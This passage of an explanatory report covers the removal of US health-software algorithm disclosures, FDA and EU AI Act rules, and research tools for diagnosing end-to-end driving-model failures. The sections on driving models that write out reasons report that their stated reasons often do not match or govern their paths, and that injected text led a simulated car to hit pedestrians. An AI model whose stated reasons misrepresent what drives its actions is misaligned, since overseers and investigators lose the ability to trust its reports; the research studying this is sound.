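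These disclosure rules mainly address the secrecy of test results. A hospital considering a sepsis score can see the vendor's claimed accuracy and which patients it was measured on, and compare its own results with that claim. The disclosures don't include the model's weights, and they might not have revealed that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. They also don't make complex models easier to understand or supply missing outcome data.

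Both duties still formally apply in early December 2026, but they are about to end. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on 29 December, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and the disclosures with them. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that ONC justified dropping the disclosures partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The final version, which ONC issued on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the disclosures, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

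ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects the whole package, which covers more than the disclosures, to save $1.55 billion.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers are the people who buy and oversee the software. If one person on a purchasing committee reads the disclosures and asks for better evidence, the disclosures have served their purpose even if no doctor opens them. But neither side seems to have shown that a disclosure led a hospital to find a failure sooner, and the rule will have been in force for less than two years.

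Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large academic hospital may well get it, but a small rural one has less bargaining power and fewer people to review it. The anti-discrimination rule won't solve this problem, because it makes hospitals responsible for looking for discriminatory tools but doesn't require vendors to help them.

### The FDA and the European Union

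The FDA reviews software that analyses medical images as a medical device, so the wrist program would need its authorisation. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. In principle, this gives vendors a reason to avoid secrecy and complexity. However, the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and now leaves more of this software unregulated, including some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. Vendors whose programs are exempt from review don't have to meet the FDA's demands for evidence.

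The FDA's policy on monitoring software that counts as a medical device consists largely of recommendations. Guidance from December 2024 explains how manufacturers can get future changes to a model authorised in advance if they specify how they will test each one, which mostly speeds up repairs. Draft guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure it. These documents address missing records, but they don't create a general duty to measure a model's accuracy at each hospital that uses it.

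The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which covers most programs that read scans. The manufacturer must tell hospitals how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail, which reduces secrecy. The system must log events automatically, and the manufacturer must collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties address the problem of missing records, but no one can identify a missed cancer from a log of inputs and outputs without linking the log to the later diagnosis.

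The Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This requirement comes closest to addressing complexity, but it doesn't ban neural networks or require publishing weights. A manufacturer might try to comply by adding heat maps, which would do little to help clinicians detect failures if they respond to the maps as they did in the experiments.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software for triaging emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and regulating them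 under the EU's medical device law instead. That law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but it was not written with learned models in mind.

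## Diagnosis tools and recording rules for driving models

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's car had recorded a label and a predicted path for Elaine Herzberg at each step. An end-to-end driving model may produce neither. If a car using such a model hit somebody, its log might contain only the images, the planned path and the control commands. An investigator couldn't tell from these whether the model had failed to detect the person, had predicted that the person would stop, or had detected the danger and given it too little weight.

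### Side outputs and attention displays

Many end-to-end models do produce labels, because developers also train them on auxiliary tasks such as detecting objects. But a recorded label explains a crash only if the planner used it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes models that use their detections for planning and models that don't. InterFuser predicts a map of the objects around the car and calculates its target speed from that map, so a person missing from the map could explain why the car didn't slow down. TF++ computes its detections and its path from the same internal numbers, but doesn't use the detections to compute the path. The car's log could therefore contain the label "pedestrian" even when the predicted path runs through that person.

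Attention displays, which highlight the parts of the image that the model weighted most, also may not show why the model acted. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a model to spread its internal activity over distinct regions of the image, and it committed fewer traffic offences in a simulator. They checked the highlighting by measuring how well it correlated with the car's control signals. But the car in front may be highlighted whenever the model brakes, even if the model is braking for a red light.

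Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, built a model that picks from four actions and then from 21 fixed reasons, such as "traffic light is green". The part that picks the reasons receives the chosen action as an input, so it explains a decision the model has already made. The researchers scored the reasons against human labels, so a model that stopped because of a shadow would be marked correct for picking "traffic light" if the light happened to be red.

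### Breaking a choice of path into concepts

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for the causes inside the network. They mainly studied GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. It has separate outputs for different parts of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

Just before the scoring, the network summarises each candidate path and the scene as a list of numbers, x. Each number mixes several things, so people can't read the list directly. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites x as a combination of "features":

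x ≈ Dz.

Here z measures how strongly each of 256 features is present, and D contains each feature's pattern of numbers. Training makes Dz as close to x as possible while allowing only 64 features to be active at a time. This pushes each feature towards a single concept. The researchers named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. Several responded to a car ahead, and another to yellow road markings at left turns.

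They then measured how much each feature mattered to each part of the score:

effect of feature i on score h = average of |score h − score h with feature i set to its usual value|.

If setting the "car ahead" feature to its usual value lowered the traffic-light score from 0.95 to 0.80 in one scene, the feature's effect in that scene would be 0.15.

A "car ahead" feature influenced the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights in the training data, so the model could use the car in front as a shortcut. A model that relied heavily on this feature might respond less to a red light on an empty road, but the researchers didn't test this, and the model already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. In a second model, iPad, they found that the rear camera had no measurable influence on the features or the prediction, which an engineer would want to know before trusting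 the car to change lanes.

They also improved GTRS without retraining it, by switching off three features while it ran.

| | Features added, none switched off | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. The altered model therefore scored higher, but it drove more cautiously.

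This is weaker evidence for diagnosis than it looks. The researchers chose one of the three features because it lowered several scores, and the other two because they correlated with it. They don't report what any of the three represents, so they repaired the model without establishing what was wrong. They also didn't compare this with switching off three random features. That comparison matters because a larger autoencoder with nothing switched off also beat the original model, scoring 0.552.

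### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some newer models produce a written reason along with the path. The best-studied are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which typically write reasons like "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how NVIDIA built the training texts. Annotators first recorded the possible causes, using only what was visible before the decision, so that the model wouldn't learn to justify braking with something that happened later. They then chose the driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes.

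A separate component generates the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this component uses the stored image data and the car's recent motion as well as the text. It can therefore base the path on the images even if the text is wrong.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. In 50 of them the text was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't in the scene, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the other 100, the planned path matched the text in 74, so the text was both reliable and consistent with the path in about half of the sample. The researchers picked scenes for variety, and the figure might be better in everyday driving. Mismatches were a useful warning, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with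 two of the 74 matching ones.

A second test gives a much worse result for the same model. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) looked at 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5's text described an upcoming move to the left or right. The path ended on the described side in only 71, which is no better than chance. The method probably explains part of the difference between the two tests. Manalu and colleagues judged the direction by where the path ended, apparently without allowing for bends in the road. If the text describes a small nudge to the left and the road curves right, a good path ends on the right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks became more accurate when they measured the path relative to its lane, and they had also set aside the unreliable texts before looking for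 mismatches.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the text influenced the path, since both could follow from the same images. To test for influence, researchers change only the text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*. When they inserted text about a stopped car into Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. They also put an obstacle on the road and inserted text describing the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane.

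Another model, ORION, produced text that usually agreed with its driving, more so than Alpamayo's. But when the researchers took a text that made ORION slow down and shuffled the words into nonsense, it slowed down just as much. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it down almost twice as much. An investigator who read ORION's log after a crash would find a sensible explanation whose meaning had little effect on what the car did.

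Manalu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text on recorded drives instead of in a simulator. Reversing the decision in the text moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a harmless rewording did. They call the link between text and action weak because the shift, averaged over the whole path, was only a fifth of that caused by blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding standard, since removing the camera input should affect the path more than editing a sentence does, and two metres can determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk.

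Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect when they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tried this on only one scene. The simulator result probably overstates the text's influence. Alpamayo learned from real images, so it may have got less information from the simulator's graphics and relied more on the text, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The text seems to influence this model's path, though usually less than the images do.

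Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily make its text more truthful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo versions from before and after a round of training on 200 samples. The paths often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. Developers can reward a model for keeping its text and path consistent, but *Commit2Drive* (2026) points out that such rewards don't guarantee consistency.

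A driving model's written reasons can still be a useful alarm. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added fog, noise and bad lighting to the inputs of Alpamayo R1. When the written reason changed, the path shifted 5.3 times as far as when it stayed the same. Changes in the text can flag a problem even if fog disturbed the reason and the path independently, as it may well have. But because of that possibility, an investigator diagnosing a failure should treat the written reason as a hypothesis to test.

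### Replaying and altering the scene

Engineers can test such a hypothesis by replaying the recorded scene with something changed. Suppose a car fails to brake for a person pushing a bicycle. An engineer replays the recording 20 times, and the car fails to brake in 18 of them. She edits the bicycle out of the images and runs another 20 replays, and the car fails in only two. The bicycle is very likely part of the cause, which she can tell without examining the model's internals. She should also try editing out a litter bin of about the same size instead, in case the model is reacting to traces of the editing.

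Manalu and colleagues did something similar with real recordings, removing the object given in the model's text as the reason for its action. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always follow the new text. Yu and colleagues used a simulator with three-dimensional scenes rebuilt from real drives. This allows longer tests because the view changes as the simulated car moves.

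When several objects contributed to a crash, removing them one at a time can be misleading. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for such crashes.

- A set S is a sufficient explanation if the same crash happens with only S present, and no smaller part of S would do.
- A set N is a necessary explanation if removing N from V prevents that crash, and removing any smaller part of N would not.

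In their example, a small simulated car with a neural network at the wheel hits obstacle 6 on a track full of obstacles.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation. An engineer who wants more examples of the fault can keep these three and vary everything else. But removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation, which shows what would have had to be different. (Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the crash, but only because the car can't hit something that isn't there.)

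Nineteen obstacles have over half a million possible combinations, so the researchers needed a shortcut for finding necessary explanations. They remove obstacles at random 50 times and give each obstacle a "responsibility" of 1 divided by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevents the crash. Obstacle 3 would get 1/2. They then remove the most responsible obstacles first until the crash disappears, and put back any that don't matter. Averaged over all the tracks, this took 367 drives in a simple simulator, compared with 619 for trying sets in order of size. The difference was smaller in a more realistic simulator (647 drives instead of 795).

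They also used the explanations to find small changes to the scene that would prevent the crash. In the simple simulator, these changes prevented it as reliably as random changes did, but were smaller. In the realistic simulator, these changes were smaller and also prevented the crash more often than random ones.

The method has limits as a diagnosis. It counts the original crash as prevented even if removing an obstacle makes the car hit a different one. The obstacles were separate objects that the researchers could move freely, but fog or a worn lane marking is harder to remove from a scene. The method also shows which objects the crash depended on, but not why the network handled them badly. For Uber's car, it might have identified the bicycle as a cause without revealing that the software discarded a person's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

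### What cars have to record

Replay depends on a recording of what the cameras and other sensors detected, which current rules don't generally require. The federal crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes but doesn't specify what data a car must store.

| | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| American event data recorder | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belt and airbags around a crash | The owner, others with consent or a court order, and federal investigators |
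| European event data recorder | Similar | National authorities, for accident research and without identifying the car |
| UN Regulation 157 | When the system went on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision, plus the software version | Depends on national law |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations | Official inspectors |
| Ethical black box (a proposal) | Sensor data and the system's internal state | Accident investigators |

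Event data recorders were designed for studying crashes between ordinary cars. American rules don't require cars to have one, but they set the minimum data that an installed recorder must capture. The traditional minimum is two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. A rule from December 2024 raises this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds in later cars. The European Union requires recorders in all new cars.

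US rules require a recorder to save its data when an airbag goes off or the car's speed suddenly changes by about 5 mph. A two-tonne car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 39 mph loses only a little over 1 mph from the impact itself, so the recorder might save nothing in a crash like the one in Tempe.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The log it requires can show whether the person or the system was driving, which matters for liability. Such a log would also have been useful in the American crash registers, where companies often withhold the software version. But an entry for "emergency manoeuvre" doesn't show what the system was reacting to, and if the system never reacted, there may be no entry until the collision.

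The British law creates inspectors who can enter premises, take evidence and demand information, so that they can learn from incidents rather than assign blame. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. These powers would have helped with the kind of delay that American authorities faced with Cruise, when the company knew what had happened and officials didn't. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Inspectors still won't be able to recover data that a car never stored, so their investigations will depend heavily on the recording requirements.

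The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017 as a flight recorder for robots. It would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. For a modular car, the internal state would include labels and predicted paths like Uber's. For an end-to-end model, it would mostly be numbers that investigators could interpret only with tools like those of Motzkus and Bernhard. The sensor data would be more useful because investigators could replay them.

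A short recording needs little storage. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example with input images of 448 by 280 pixels. Thirty seconds of such images from four cameras, each taking ten a second, take up about 450 megabytes uncompressed. The car would also have to store its speed and recent motion, the exact software version and the planned paths. Alpamayo generates each path from random noise, so an exact replay would need the same random numbers, although investigators could instead run the scene many times and see how often the model fails. Privacy is a more serious objection, since the cameras film passers-by, but a car could delete the recording after a few minutes unless there was an incident.

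Even with a perfect recording, investigators would need to test the model on altered scenes. They wouldn't need its weights, so the company could keep the model secret and run the scenes they request. Investigators would then have to trust the company to use the right version and report every result.

### Use in real crash investigations

Of these tools, only replay was clearly used in the crash investigations described earlier. Uber replayed the Tempe data to test a repair after investigators had worked out the sequence of events from the log, so the replay didn't locate the fault. In the Tesla and Cruise cases, investigators relied on logs and video. No published crash investigation appears to have used concept features, a model's written reasons, or sufficient and necessary explanations. Researchers have tried these only on research models, in simulators or on recorded drives.

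Tesla has described recent versions of Full Self-Driving as end-to-end, so the federal inquiries into its crashes in fog and glare may show how much investigators can learn without a log of each module's output. NHTSA can demand Tesla's data and ask the company to rerun the scenes, but outsiders will see the results only if the agency publishes them.
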